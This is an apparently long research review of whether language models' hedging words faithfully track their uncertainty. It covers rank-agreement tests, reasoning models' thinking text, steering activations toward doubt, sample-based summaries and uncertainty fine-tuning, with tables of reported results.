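A model could use different levels of confidence on different tasks and still keep its hedges in the same order. Much of the apparent consistency in this order came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. With "no hedge" counted as one of the markers, 11 of the 13 models had a ranking agreement of at least 0.68. When Liu and Cohan removed it, agreement fell for 11 models, and the median dropped from 0.77 to 0.39. Agreement fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash.

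That difference may not help a user much either. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined hedges that models added without being asked and found that 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. However, about three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. A user given a right answer and a wrong one would identify the right one from the wording alone only about 56% of the time. These figures measure whether answers were correct, not how much a model's answers varied.

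Qwen3-32B's reported drop in agreement, from 0.88 to 0.27, is hard to reconcile with its printed values. The rank correlation among the six hedges, averaged over every pair of the 11 tasks, is about 0.66, well above 0.27. Adding one marker that always ranks first to six hedges whose rankings agree at 0.27 would raise the agreement to only about 0.54, not 0.88. The paper averages correlations with a transformation that gives extreme values more weight, which may explain part of the discrepancy, and hedges outside the printed six may have been less consistent. The fall across 11 models is probably real, but its exact size is doubtful.

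A rank correlation is also a harsh test when the values are so close. On MMLU, "likely" is at 0.92 and "presumably" at 0.91, so a tiny change would swap them. That swap would count as much as one between adjacent words with very different values, even though it would make no difference to a reader.

### Coarse bands

Liu and Cohan also plotted how the hedges' values were distributed within each task. Smaller models tended to have one main cluster of values, while larger ones had several clusters of similar size. Liu and Cohan interpret these clusters as distinct levels of uncertainty within a narrow range. The paper doesn't test whether the same hedges fall into the same cluster on every task, which a user would need to know.

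The six printed hedges for Qwen3-32B suggest that models may use hedges consistently in their own way. On all of the 11 tasks except SimpleQA, "might" and "possibly" both have lower values than the other four. A user could therefore treat "might" and "possibly" as signs that this model is less sure than when it writes "probably", at least when comparing answers on the same subject. The gap between the two groups averages about 0.32 on WNLI but less than 0.1 on PopQA, so this distinction would often be of little use on obscure trivia.

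The bands don't give the words a fixed level of confidence. For a product with a narrow subject, such as one that only answers biology questions, a developer could sample its answers to learn what level of confidence each word indicates. This would be much harder for a general chatbot, because its users change subject without warning.

Coarse information may still be enough for some purposes. Duan and colleagues report that the values they learned for each model's hedges predicted correctness better than other methods that need only one answer, and about as well as methods that need several. This suggests that a model's hedges can help find mistakes, whether or not they match how much its sampled answers vary.

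### One hedge per sentence and at least ten uses

The limit of one hedge per sentence probably didn't create these results. When Liu and Cohan removed it for three models, the reported averages ranged from about 1.0 to 1.4 hedges per sentence. Duan and colleagues also observe that models typically use one hedge at a time, whereas people often combine them. But an average near 1.4 means combinations weren't rare on some tasks. The study can't show whether a phrase like "I'm not certain, but I believe" expresses a more specific level of confidence than either part alone.

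The ten-use threshold matters more for the rankings. With a standard deviation of 0.18, the average of ten sentences has a 95% margin of error of about 0.11. That margin is larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring hedges, so rare hedges could easily swap ranks by chance. The margin is wider for accuracy, where each answer counts as 0 or 1. Liu, Zong and colleagues put it at about 23 percentage points for ten uses and 10 points for 50.

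Raising the threshold from ten uses to 20, 50 and 100 changed little for the five models that Liu and Cohan tested. Qwen3-32B's ranking agreement, for example, fell from 0.88 at ten uses to 0.82 at 100. But the check included unhedged sentences, so it doesn't show whether rare hedges caused the weak agreement among the hedges themselves. GPT-5's results are some indirect evidence that they didn't. Its average number of sentences per hedge was 524 at every threshold, which suggests that it had no rare hedges, yet its agreement fell from 0.83 to 0.33 without the unhedged sentences. In the earlier study of accuracy, the average ranking agreement was 0.21 at both ten and 100 uses.

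### The effect of a prompt about self-knowledge

Liu and Cohan also tested four models with a prompt, adapted from *MetaFaith*, that described them as aware of their own confidence. Each model's hedges became harder to tell apart, as the spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.18 to 0.11 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.17 to 0.12 for Qwen3-32B. The error within a task rose slightly for all four, by 0.01 to 0.04.

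The hedges' values moved closer together with the *MetaFaith* prompt. We would expect them to move apart if the prompt had helped models save their weaker hedges for their less stable answers, so the result fits better with the prompt just making models sound milder. This evidence is limited because the prompt lacked the list of hedges used in the main *MetaFaith* results, and the paper doesn't report how much the prompt changed these models' cMFG. The models may also have switched to a different set of hedges, which would change the spread even if they were no worse at distinguishing their stable answers from their unstable ones.

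## Reasoning models and their thinking text

The faithfulness scores so far come mostly from short answers. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out their working before they answer, often in several thousand words, and much of it sounds doubtful. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) looked at which words go with expressed uncertainty when four such models solve mathematics problems. "Wait" was the most common, at 73.0%, followed by "maybe" at 32.9%. "Perhaps" and "might" were both below 10%.

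Gani, Meskin, Liu and Cohan found in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* that the wording of a step in this working was only weakly related to whether the model would write the same step again. A user who takes a "wait" as a sign that the model is unsure at that point may therefore be wrong. Prompts asking for faithful hedges made almost no difference.

### Why the usual resampling fails

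To measure how much a short answer varies, researchers draw 20 more answers and count how many contradict it. But thinking text has no obvious unit to compare. Gani and colleagues split it at blank lines, so a step can be anything from a single "Hmm" to half a page of algebra.

Two runs also take different routes. One might begin with a film's director and the other with the film's alternative titles. Their third steps would then be unrelated, so they would not contradict each other however unsure the model was. Later steps also depend on earlier ones. For example, "So *x* is 7" makes sense only after the equation that introduced *x*, and a run that chose a different equation may never mention *x*.

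### Fixing the first steps and resampling the next

The team's solution, prefix-conditioned sampling, keeps the beginning of the text and resamples only what comes next:

1. Take the question and all the steps before the one to be scored, and leave them unchanged.
2. Have the model continue from that point ten times, writing up to 200 tokens each time.
3. Have a small judge model decide whether each continuation is consistent with the original step.
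4. Use the share of consistent continuations as the step's intrinsic confidence.

Here is a made-up example for the question about who wrote *The Dress*:

- Step 1: "*The Dress* is a Dutch film from 1996."
- Step 2: "Alex van Warmerdam directed it."
- Step 3: "He usually writes his own films, so he probably wrote this one."

To score step 3, the team keeps the question and the first two steps and draws ten continuations. If seven agree that van Warmerdam wrote the film and three name someone else, the confidence is 0.7. "Probably" has a decisiveness of about 0.69, so the step scores 0.99. The text's score is the average over its steps. Because each step needs ten continuations, the team scored at most 20 steps per text, always including the first and last. Scoring up to 100 steps gave nearly the same averages.

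Because the method fixes the earlier steps, its confidence estimates whether the model would write the same next step, not whether it would reach the same answer in a fresh run. For example, once step 2 has named van Warmerdam, few continuations will bring up Harold Pinter, so step 3 can look stable even if eight of 20 fresh runs would have ended with Pinter.

Work on models that answer questions about images suggests that this matters. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that the probability of the final answer rises during reasoning, almost equally fast for right and wrong answers. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) compared two versions of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. In the version that answers directly, the spread of the answer's token probabilities ranked a hallucinated answer as less certain than a correct one about 90% of the time. In the version that thinks first, the figure was 49%, no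 better than chance. It was 72% for a thinking model from another family, so the loss isn't universal.

### Two measures from inside the model

Gani and colleagues also used two measures that require access to a model's internals. The first, DeepConf, takes the five most likely next tokens at each point in the text, averages the negative logarithms of their probabilities, divides the average by 8 and caps the result at 1. The value is high when one token dominates, because the other four then have tiny probabilities.

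The score isn't a probability. It is 0.46 when the top token has a 96% chance and the next four have 1% each, and 0.20, the lowest value the formula allows, when all five have 20%. The team chose the divisor of 8 after looking at the range of values in early tests, and a different divisor would have changed the gap between confidence and decisiveness. A rank correlation depends much less on that choice.

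The second measure, Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC), uses the model's hidden states, the internal activations it computes for each token, to find links between a step and the one before. It averages the token probabilities through those links, then gives the result a weight of 40% and the confidence carried over from earlier steps a weight of 60%. If the running confidence is 0.9 and a new step gets 0.5 by itself, the new value is 0.74. A single low-confidence step lowers the score only partly, but its effect lasts for several steps.

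### What the three measures found

The main results cover two open models. DeepSeek-R1-8B is a small model trained on reasoning written by the full DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B is a larger model from the Qwen family. Both answered up to 1,000 questions from each of five sets: AIME (competition mathematics), SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions), HLE (expert questions on many subjects), LegalBench (legal reasoning) and MuSR (reasoning about short stories). Gemini 2.5 Flash scored how decisive each step was.

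The table gives averages over the five sets with an ordinary prompt. The last column is the Spearman correlation between decisiveness and confidence across steps, averaged over models, question sets and prompts.

| Measure of confidence | Confidence, DeepSeek-R1-8B | Confidence, QwQ-32B | cMFG*, DeepSeek-R1-8B | cMFG*, QwQ-32B | Correlation with wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities (DeepConf) | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
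| Hidden states (RCC) | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Resampled steps | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.16 |

Which model appears more confident, and which more faithful, depends on the measure. The measures can also give different scores for a single text. In one LegalBench example, QwQ-32B's thinking text had an average decisiveness of 0.57. The model's confidence was 0.68 by DeepConf, 0.73 by RCC and 0.88 by resampling, so the same text got faithfulness scores of 0.87, 0.75 and 0.62.

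Gani and colleagues interpret the cMFG* scores as showing a moderate ability to align wording with confidence. Wording unrelated to confidence can reach similar scores, so the correlations are better evidence. With a correlation of 0.16, a reader can infer very little from a hedge about whether the model would write that step again. The true relationship is probably somewhat stronger, because ten samples give a noisy estimate and the judge models make mistakes.

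DeepConf's higher correlation is harder to interpret, because the style of the text might affect both wording and token probabilities, even if the hedges had nothing to do with doubt about the answer. For example, a line of routine algebra contains no hedges and its tokens are easy to predict, while a sentence that begins "Hmm, maybe" could continue in many ways.

Confidence measured by resampling can also be misleading. In one MuSR story, Emily moves a logbook from its usual place in the passenger cabin to the cockpit dashboard, and the model must say where Charles would look for it. QwQ-32B wrote three steps and wrongly chose the dashboard, with a resampling confidence of 1.00. DeepSeek-R1-8B wrote 147 steps and correctly chose the cabin, with a confidence of 0.54. A long exploration has many points at which the model could reasonably have tried something else first, and each can lower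 its measured confidence.

Short answers usually err by sounding too confident. The thinking text sounded more confident than the model was in 45% of cases and less confident in 46%, with the model's confidence measured by resampling.

### Training that adds hesitation

The team tested how reasoning training affects hedges by comparing two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained further on two million pieces of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. On SuperGPQA, the median response length rose from about 800 tokens to 7,300 for one model and 8,100 for the other. The confidence and cMFG* figures below use RCC.

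| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence | cMFG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning version | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning version | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

Both models came to sound much less sure, while their confidence as measured by RCC rose slightly. When measured by DeepConf, confidence rose for Llama but fell from 0.91 to 0.82 for Qwen2.5-7B, much less than its decisiveness did. The cMFG* scores also fell on AIME, but by less. Gani and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes models sound more cautious without making the caution faithful.

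The fall in the scores makes the original models look better than they were. Qwen2.5-7B stated almost everything flatly and scored 0.88 because its measured confidence was high almost everywhere. That score isn't evidence that it hedged the right steps. The comparison also didn't include resampling, so it doesn't show whether the steps with more hesitation were less stable.

Still, a model trained to copy DeepSeek-R1's text could learn to write "wait" where R1 tends to, even if its own uncertainty arises at different points. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examined three other reasoning models. It divided each thinking text at the point where the model settled on its answer, then counted sentences that opened with words such as "wait", "but" or "check". "Wait" and "but" were among the most frequent of these words both before and after that point. A model may have good reason to check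 an answer it has settled on, but a reader can't assume that "wait" means the model is still undecided.

Other comparisons suggest that the kind of training matters more than size. Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B share a base model, but on HLE with DeepConf, Qwen3-8B scored 0.55 and DeepSeek-R1-8B scored 0.79. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.74, lower than the 8B model distilled from it.

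All these results depend on how the judge model scores hesitation. When the team checked its scores, they correlated at 0.88 with survey values for 300 short answers and at 0.63 with people's ratings of longer texts. Neither check used thinking text, and the survey covers phrases such as "probably" but not "wait". The judge's instructions also assign a decisiveness of 0.011 to a pair of questions, the first of which is "Are you open to changing your view?" Models often pose questions while they reason, and the judge may have scored those steps as extremely doubtful even though they made no claim.

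### Prompts that change the answers more than the hedges

Gani and colleagues tried two prompts from *MetaFaith* on DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B. The first was the "perception" prompt, reworded to apply to the model's reasoning. The second combined that prompt with the claim about self-knowledge and the list of hedges. Neither prompt changed either model's average cMFG* by more than 0.01 on any of the three measures.

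The prompts hardly changed the wording either. With the combined prompt, average decisiveness went from 0.72 to 0.74 for DeepSeek-R1-8B and from 0.63 to 0.62 for QwQ-32B. If such prompts raise scores on short answers by making them all sound milder, they had less room to do so here, because thinking text already sounds mild.

DeepSeek-R1-8B's accuracy did change, rising from 0.50 to 0.55 on average and from 0.63 to 0.77 on AIME. On another MuSR story, about where a photographer's assistant would look for a lens, the model wrote 11 steps with the ordinary prompt and answered incorrectly. With the combined prompt, it wrote 75 steps, which mentioned that the lenses had a special place in the safe, and answered correctly. On AIME, much of the model's working ran close to the length limit, so the gain there may have come simply from a prompt that made it finish sooner.

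### Doubt in the working, none in the answer

The study scored the steps of the thinking text but did not separately score the final answer's wording, so it doesn't show whether hedges in the working are more faithful than those in the final answer. The nearest comparison, between early and late steps, gave no consistent result. DeepSeek-R1-8B became slightly less faithful towards the end of its working, and QwQ-32B became more faithful.

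The LegalBench example suggests why the comparison would be worth making. The question was whether a sentence about powers of attorney overruled an earlier court decision. In its working, QwQ-32B wrote, "I'm uncertain because the absence of prior case details makes it speculative." Its final answer gave a firm explanation and ended with a plain "No". Anyone who read only the answer would have missed the doubt. But resampling put the model's confidence at 0.88, so by that measure the firm answer reflected its confidence better than the hesitant working did. The team picked this single example as an illustration, so it can't show how often the working and the answer differ in this way.

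Reasoning models look better on factual calibration. In 2025, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. The two findings are compatible, because a model might use its reasoning to judge more accurately whether its answer is right, even if the hedges along the way are a poor guide to which steps are stable.

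### Gemini 3 and GPT-5 with little or no thinking

Gani and colleagues tested only open models. The best available scores for recent commercial models come from the 2026 paper in which Liu and colleagues introduced cMFG*. They gave three commercial models a short version of the *MetaFaith* prompt, without the list of hedges, and averaged cMFG* over ten sets of questions. The table also shows scores on the two trivia sets and SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

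| Model | Average | PopQA | SimpleQA | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.77 |

These scores are for short answers. The team switched thinking off where it could and otherwise used the lowest setting, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scores therefore can't be compared with those for thinking text, and they don't show how the models hedge when they reason at length.

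Stronger models did not always score higher. With the same prompt, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.67, ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, although it answered 28% of the questions correctly and they answered about 70%. GPT-5 did worst on PopQA and SimpleQA, where questions about obscure facts give a model the most reason to hedge. A model that never hedged would get about the same scores there if its confidence ranged over the full scale.

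These figures are somewhat less certain because Liu and colleagues scored decisiveness with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model than the one Gani and colleagues chose. When Gani and colleagues tested Flash-Lite on the 300 short answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the survey when it scored 20 texts at a time, but only 0.44 when it scored them one at a time. Liu and colleagues used a somewhat different prompt and report that their own check supported Flash-Lite as a judge, so the problem may not have affected their scores.

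Their test included no Claude models and none of the flagship models released since. The closest later measurement is from July 2026, when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested how models, including GPT-5.4, describe probabilities supplied in the prompt. When describing how likely an event was, GPT-5.4 always used the same phrase for the same most likely probability. It was just as consistent in describing how uncertain the prediction was, but its calibration score averaged only 0.37 because it used a narrow range of moderate phrases however widely the supplied probabilities were spread.

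## Steering the wording, or showing the model its own samples

When a prompt asks for faithful hedges, the model has to identify its own unstable answers, and the models tested so far have done that poorly. Two teams tried giving the model this information as it answers, without retraining it. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, altered a model's internal activations to make its wording more doubtful when its sampled answers disagreed. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *SelfReflect*, gave the model 10 or 20 of its own answers to summarize.

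### Finding a direction for doubt

As a model reads a question, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, the token's activations. Ji and colleagues looked for a pattern in these numbers that separates the questions a model will answer doubtfully from those it will answer flatly. They started with three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and questions from TriviaQA, PopQA and Natural Questions. The method has four steps:

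1. Ask the questions with a prompt that calls for precise hedging, and have a judge model score the decisiveness of each answer.
2. Form one group of questions whose answers score 0.1 or less and another whose answers score 0.95 or more.
3. At each layer, average the activations at the last token of the question, separately for the two groups.
4. Subtract the decisive group's average from the doubtful group's, and scale the result to a length of one.

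This gives a direction for each layer. Adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes makes the answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it makes them sound more certain. The effect appeared in all three models, though Qwen2.5-7B needed a larger multiple, and a direction found with TriviaQA also worked on the other two datasets. For Llama, the effect also appeared when the team sorted answers by their similarity to stock phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but..." instead of by a judge's scores, so a quirk of the judge is unlikely to explain it.

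The direction may reflect declining to answer as much as hedging. The judge's instructions assign a decisiveness of 0.6 to an answer that opens with "I'm not really sure about this, but I think", and 0.0 to one that opens with "I don't know", so most answers scoring below 0.1 were probably refusals. The list of stock phrases also includes refusals, such as "I simply don't know" and "Not a clue".

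### Wording and spread before steering

The team measured how much the answers varied by drawing ten per question and calculating their semantic entropy. The correlation between doubtful wording and entropy averaged 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.28 for Mistral and 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B. It was 0.60 for Llama 3.1 70B, which the team added for the steering tests. The team calculated these correlations across individual questions within a set, not from averages.

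For the smaller Llama, the figure ranged from 0.59 on TriviaQA to 0.05 on PopQA, and refusals probably explain much of the gap. Ten refusals all mean the same thing, so their entropy is zero even though their wording is as doubtful as possible. The model declined to answer every time on 31% of PopQA questions and 1.4% of TriviaQA questions. Ji and colleagues call this an artifact of using entropy, since a model that always declines isn't hiding any doubt.

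### How hard to push

The size of the push depends on the gap between the spread of the answers and the doubt already in the wording:

strength = (semantic entropy ÷ ln 10) − (1 − decisiveness)

The entropy of ten answers can't exceed ln 10, or about 2.3, which it reaches when all ten differ in meaning. If six answers name Alex van Warmerdam and four name Harold Pinter, the entropy is 0.67, and dividing by ln 10 gives 0.29. An answer with no hedging would therefore get a push of 0.29. If the calculated push is negative, the method applies none, so it never makes an overcautious answer sound surer.

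An even split between two answers gives only 0.30, so steering is strongest on questions whose answers vary widely. Each model also has its own maximum strength of steering, 0.4 for Mistral and 4.0 for the larger Llama. The formula can't produce a value above 1, so the team presumably rescaled the gap for some models.

Steering also requires a classifier to flag the answer as a likely error. The team fitted this classifier to predict wrong answers from the wording and the entropy, so the method relies on data about which answers were wrong as well as on the model's own samples.

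### Fewer confident errors, more refusals

The table gives averages over the three sets of questions, before and after steering. The first four columns of figures are percentages of all questions. The paper counts every wrong answer given before steering as confident, because the models rarely hedged when they gave an answer.

| Model | Confidently wrong | Wrong, hedged or not | Right | Declined | Correlation of doubt with spread |
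|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 0.34 → 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 0.28 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 0.32 → 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 29.7 → 27.0 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 0.60 → 0.76 |

Confident errors fell by about 30% on average. Slightly more than half of the fall came from models declining to answer questions they had previously got wrong, and less than half came from models hedging their wrong answers, although Ji and colleagues present the method as an alternative to abstaining that adds nuanced doubt to the answer. The models also lost about one right answer for every four wrong ones they avoided.

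The higher correlations show that the steering works, but not that the model got better at detecting its own uncertainty. The team used the entropy to calculate how strongly to steer the wording, so we would expect the wording to follow the entropy more closely afterwards.

Part of the effect doesn't depend on the direction of the push. Pushing Llama 3.1 8B in random directions with the same strength reduced its confident errors from 32.4% to 28.0%, over two fifths of the full effect. On TriviaQA, random pushes produced about three quarters of the full effect. They barely changed the wording of the wrong answers, so it isn't clear why they helped.

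In one example, the wording changed with the strength of the push. A model asked which river bounds Manhattan along with the Hudson and the East correctly named the Harlem River. With a push of 0.70, it wrote that it was "not certain about the third river" but then, oddly, named all three without hedging. At 1.4, it said it was unable to verify the name.

Steering can also remove a correct answer that the samples agree on. Llama's printed samples all name Auroras Encore as the winner of the 2013 Grand National, a British horse race, but disagree about the jockey and the winning time. The semantic entropy, which included those differences, was 1.83, and the steered model declined to name the winner. Yona and colleagues' contradiction test would have avoided this if it had scored only the horse's name, which no printed sample contradicts.

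### The price of steering

Steering requires access to the model's activations. A developer can use it on an open model, and a company such as OpenAI could use it on its own models, but a customer who only receives text can't. The developer also has to find the direction and choose a cap for each model. The tests covered only short answers.

The full method also needs ten samples and a second model to group them by meaning. To avoid this, the team trained probes to estimate both kinds of uncertainty from the activations at the end of the question. With the probes, Llama 3.1 8B's confident errors fell to 26.8%, a little over half of the drop the full method produced. On TriviaQA, they fell only from 23.3% to 22.3%. On PopQA, the average decisiveness of right answers was 0.61 with the probes and 0.80 with samples, so the model expressed more doubt in correct answers when it used the probes.

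### Describing several answers

When a steered model writes "maybe Alex van Warmerdam," it still leaves out its other candidate, Harold Pinter. Kirchhof and colleagues tested whether a response could describe the full range of the model's possible answers, as in "It was probably Alex van Warmerdam, but possibly Harold Pinter." This would also help with ambiguous questions. If a question could refer to either a film or a book, the response could give both release dates.

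The faithfulness score doesn't check whether a response includes the right alternatives, so they developed a new measure, also called SelfReflect. It tests whether a summary of the answers is as useful as the answers themselves for filling in missing words:

1. Draw 50 answers to a question, and a further 50 to use as tests.
2. Blank out one word of a test answer.
3. Have a judge model predict the missing word after reading the summary, and again after reading the first 50 answers.
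4. Add up the differences between the two sets of word probabilities and divide by two.
5. Repeat for the other words and test answers, leaving out common words such as "the", and take the average.

In the paper's example, the question is who was the first prime minister of Australia, and the judge completes the sentence "Edmund _ was elected in 1901". After reading the summary, it gives "Barton" a probability of 70% and "Deakin" 28%. After reading the answers, it gives them 78% and 18%. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is about 0.1. A perfect summary would score zero, and the paper multiplies the scores by 1,000 to make them easier to read.

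A fuller example uses seven answers about who received the first Nobel Prize in Physics. Four name Wilhelm Röntgen, two name Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman together, and one names Henri Becquerel.

| Summary | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Röntgen, with no alternatives | 102 |
| Most likely Röntgen, but possibly Lorentz and Zeeman or Becquerel | 84 |
| The same, with a mention of Röntgen's discovery of X-rays | 78 |
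| Most likely Becquerel, but possibly Lorentz and Zeeman or Röntgen | 92 |

Both details and alternatives improve the score, so it doesn't measure uncertainty alone. Naming the wrong answer as the most likely one hurts the score less than leaving out the alternatives. The Becquerel summary scores better than the flat Röntgen answer, although many readers would find it more misleading.

The measure did well in checks. In 93% of comparisons, it scored a good summary above one that left out some possibilities or details. It was less sensitive to likelihoods, scoring a summary that showed which answers were more likely above a bare "either A or B" only 73% of the time. Its agreement with people's choices between summaries was 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.72 agreement among the people.

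### Prompts and reasoning made the summaries worse

Kirchhof and colleagues tested 20 open models on 3,000 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They compared each model's ordinary answer with a summary it wrote when asked to cover all the main possibilities, either directly or after reasoning about them. They also had the model summarize its own samples. The table shows six of the models.

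| Model | Ordinary answer | Summary on request | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 10 samples | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 | 88 |
| Phi 4 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 | 96 |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 93 | – | 96 | 86 | 85 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 96 | – | 105 | 91 | 90 |

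Without samples, the summaries were usually worse than the ordinary answer. Only three models improved, by at most two points. An ordinary answer is hard to improve on when a model nearly always gives the same one, as Gemma 3 27B did on 71% of the questions. But the prompts told the models to give a single answer when only one was clear, so a model that could follow that instruction accurately shouldn't have done much worse.

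To see what went wrong, the team checked 1,500 summaries that Qwen2.5-72B wrote after reasoning. The summaries offered alternatives for 85% of the questions on which the model's samples disagreed, but also for 67% of those on which they agreed. Part of that difference comes from pooling easy and hard question sets. On SimpleQA, the figures were 88% and 91%, so there was no sign that the model offered alternatives more often when its samples disagreed. On TriviaQA, they were 81% and 58%, which suggests that it did so to a modest degree.

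For example, the ten printed samples all date the artist Tatsuo Miyajima's first solo exhibition to 1988, but the summary added that it might have been 1986. In another case, the model was right to express doubt about when the Colombian municipality of Valdivia was founded, but it suggested two dates in 1679. The printed samples give ten different dates, none of them in 1679.

The results for reasoning models are less certain than they appear in the table. The team wanted to compare the models' summaries with answers given without reasoning, but couldn't switch reasoning off in QwQ-32B or in a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It used samples from Qwen2.5-32B instead, so it scored these two models' summaries against a different model's answers. The summaries scored 9 and 12 points below the ordinary answer. The two Qwen3 models, whose summaries the team compared with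 their own samples, scored only 1 and 3 points below it. Reasoning may also change which answers a model would give, in which case a summary that accurately described the new answers would still lose points.

Fine-tuning did little better. The team trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 summaries based on samples. After 20 passes through the Natural Questions examples, its score improved from 93 to 87 on those questions, but only from 94 to 93 on new questions from the same set. On TriviaQA, its score worsened from 95 to 98. The model seems to have mostly memorized individual summaries, although the experiment covers only one small model and one way of writing the training examples.

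### What the samples add, and what they cost

Summaries of 20 samples scored better than the ordinary answer for 19 of the 20 models, and scored the same for the smallest. For Qwen2.5-72B, the gain was about 4 points on TriviaQA, 6 on Natural Questions and 9 on SimpleQA. Its answers varied least on TriviaQA and most on SimpleQA, so the gain probably comes largely from the alternative answers in the samples, and not just from extra details or reusing the samples' wording.

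The summaries also included the right answer more often than the ordinary answers did. On Natural Questions, a judge model found it in 76% of the summaries based on samples and 71% of the ordinary answers. Summaries written after reasoning reached 74%, so a list of possibilities can help a user even if it misrepresents what the model would usually say.

Lists become unwieldy when the samples vary widely. When asked for the highest award in the Boys' Brigade, a British youth organization, Qwen2.5-72B summarized 50 samples by naming 11 awards. Kirchhof and colleagues estimate that about 5% of questions produce answers this varied. They suggest a vaguer answer might be better in these cases, for example saying that a company was a large British technology firm without guessing which one. Their measure wouldn't necessarily favor vaguer answers, because it ignores length, so pasting in all 50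 answers would probably score very well.

Ten samples were nearly enough. Qwen2.5-72B's score on TriviaQA was 84 with 10 samples and 82 with 100. For most models, sampling ten answers and summarizing them took two to three times as much computing time as an ordinary answer, presumably because the hardware can write several short answers at once. At the average lengths in the study, ten answers and a summary come to roughly 12 times as much text as one answer, which matters to a customer who pays by the token. Unlike steering, the method needs only text, so it would also work on a commercial model whose internals are closed.

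### Present in the model, but not in the wording

Replacing the samples with probes preserved about half of the benefit of steering, which suggests that, before the model starts its answer, the activations already carry some information about how much its answers vary. But the tests by Ghosh and colleagues suggested that probes may mainly detect the kinds of question that produce varied answers.

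The failed summaries don't show that the information is missing either. The alternatives must be available in some form, because sampling draws them from the model's own token probabilities. A single answer contains only one of them, but repeated sampling writes out several for the model to read. It can then summarize them without any self-knowledge. People who summarized Qwen2.5-72B's samples scored 90, about the same as the model's 88 on the same questions.

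To hedge faithfully, a model would need only an estimate of how often its answers agree, while a faithful summary requires the alternatives and their shares. The summaries' failure therefore doesn't rule out faithful hedging from a single answer. But Qwen2.5-72B often failed at the simpler task too, since it offered alternatives for two thirds of the questions on which its samples agreed.

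## Training a model on its own hedged samples

Steering and summarizing give a model information about its samples each time someone asks a question. With Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), a developer instead draws the samples once, adds a suitable hedge to each, and trains the model to write the hedged versions. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) tests FUT on three open models with up to 13 billion parameters. The trained models hedge without a special prompt or any extra samples. The largest model's cMFG on PopQA rose from 0.52 to 0.78, but it also called about a third of its own answers "impossible".

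### Ten samples, ten training examples

The training data comes from 5,654 PopQA questions that the team kept separate from the test questions. For each question, the method works like this:

1. Sample ten answers at a temperature of 1, with a plain prompt that doesn't mention hedging.
2. Take one answer and have a small judge model check the other nine for contradictions. The share that don't contradict it is its confidence.
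3. Look up the hedge for that confidence in a fixed table.
4. Add the hedge to the answer, then do the same for the other nine answers.
5. Train the model to write these hedged answers in response to the same prompt.

The full method would first split each answer into separate assertions, but the team skipped this step because at least 98% of the answers contained only one.

Suppose six of ten answers about who wrote *The Dress* name Alex van Warmerdam, three name Harold Pinter and one names Paul Verhoeven. (The split and the third name are made up.) Each van Warmerdam answer agrees with five of the other nine, so its confidence is 5/9, or 0.56, and its hedge is "likely". Each Pinter answer agrees with two of the other nine, which gives 0.22 and "unlikely". The Verhoeven answer agrees with none, so its hedge is "impossible". All ten answers go into the pool of training examples.

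| Other answers that agree, out of 9 | Confidence | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | impossible |
| 1 | 0.11 | almost impossible |
| 2 | 0.22 | unlikely |
| 3 | 0.33 | somewhat doubtful |
| 4 | 0.44 | possible |
| 5 or 6 | 0.56 or 0.67 | likely |
| 7 | 0.78 | quite likely |
| 8 | 0.89 | very likely |
| 9 | 1.00 | certain |

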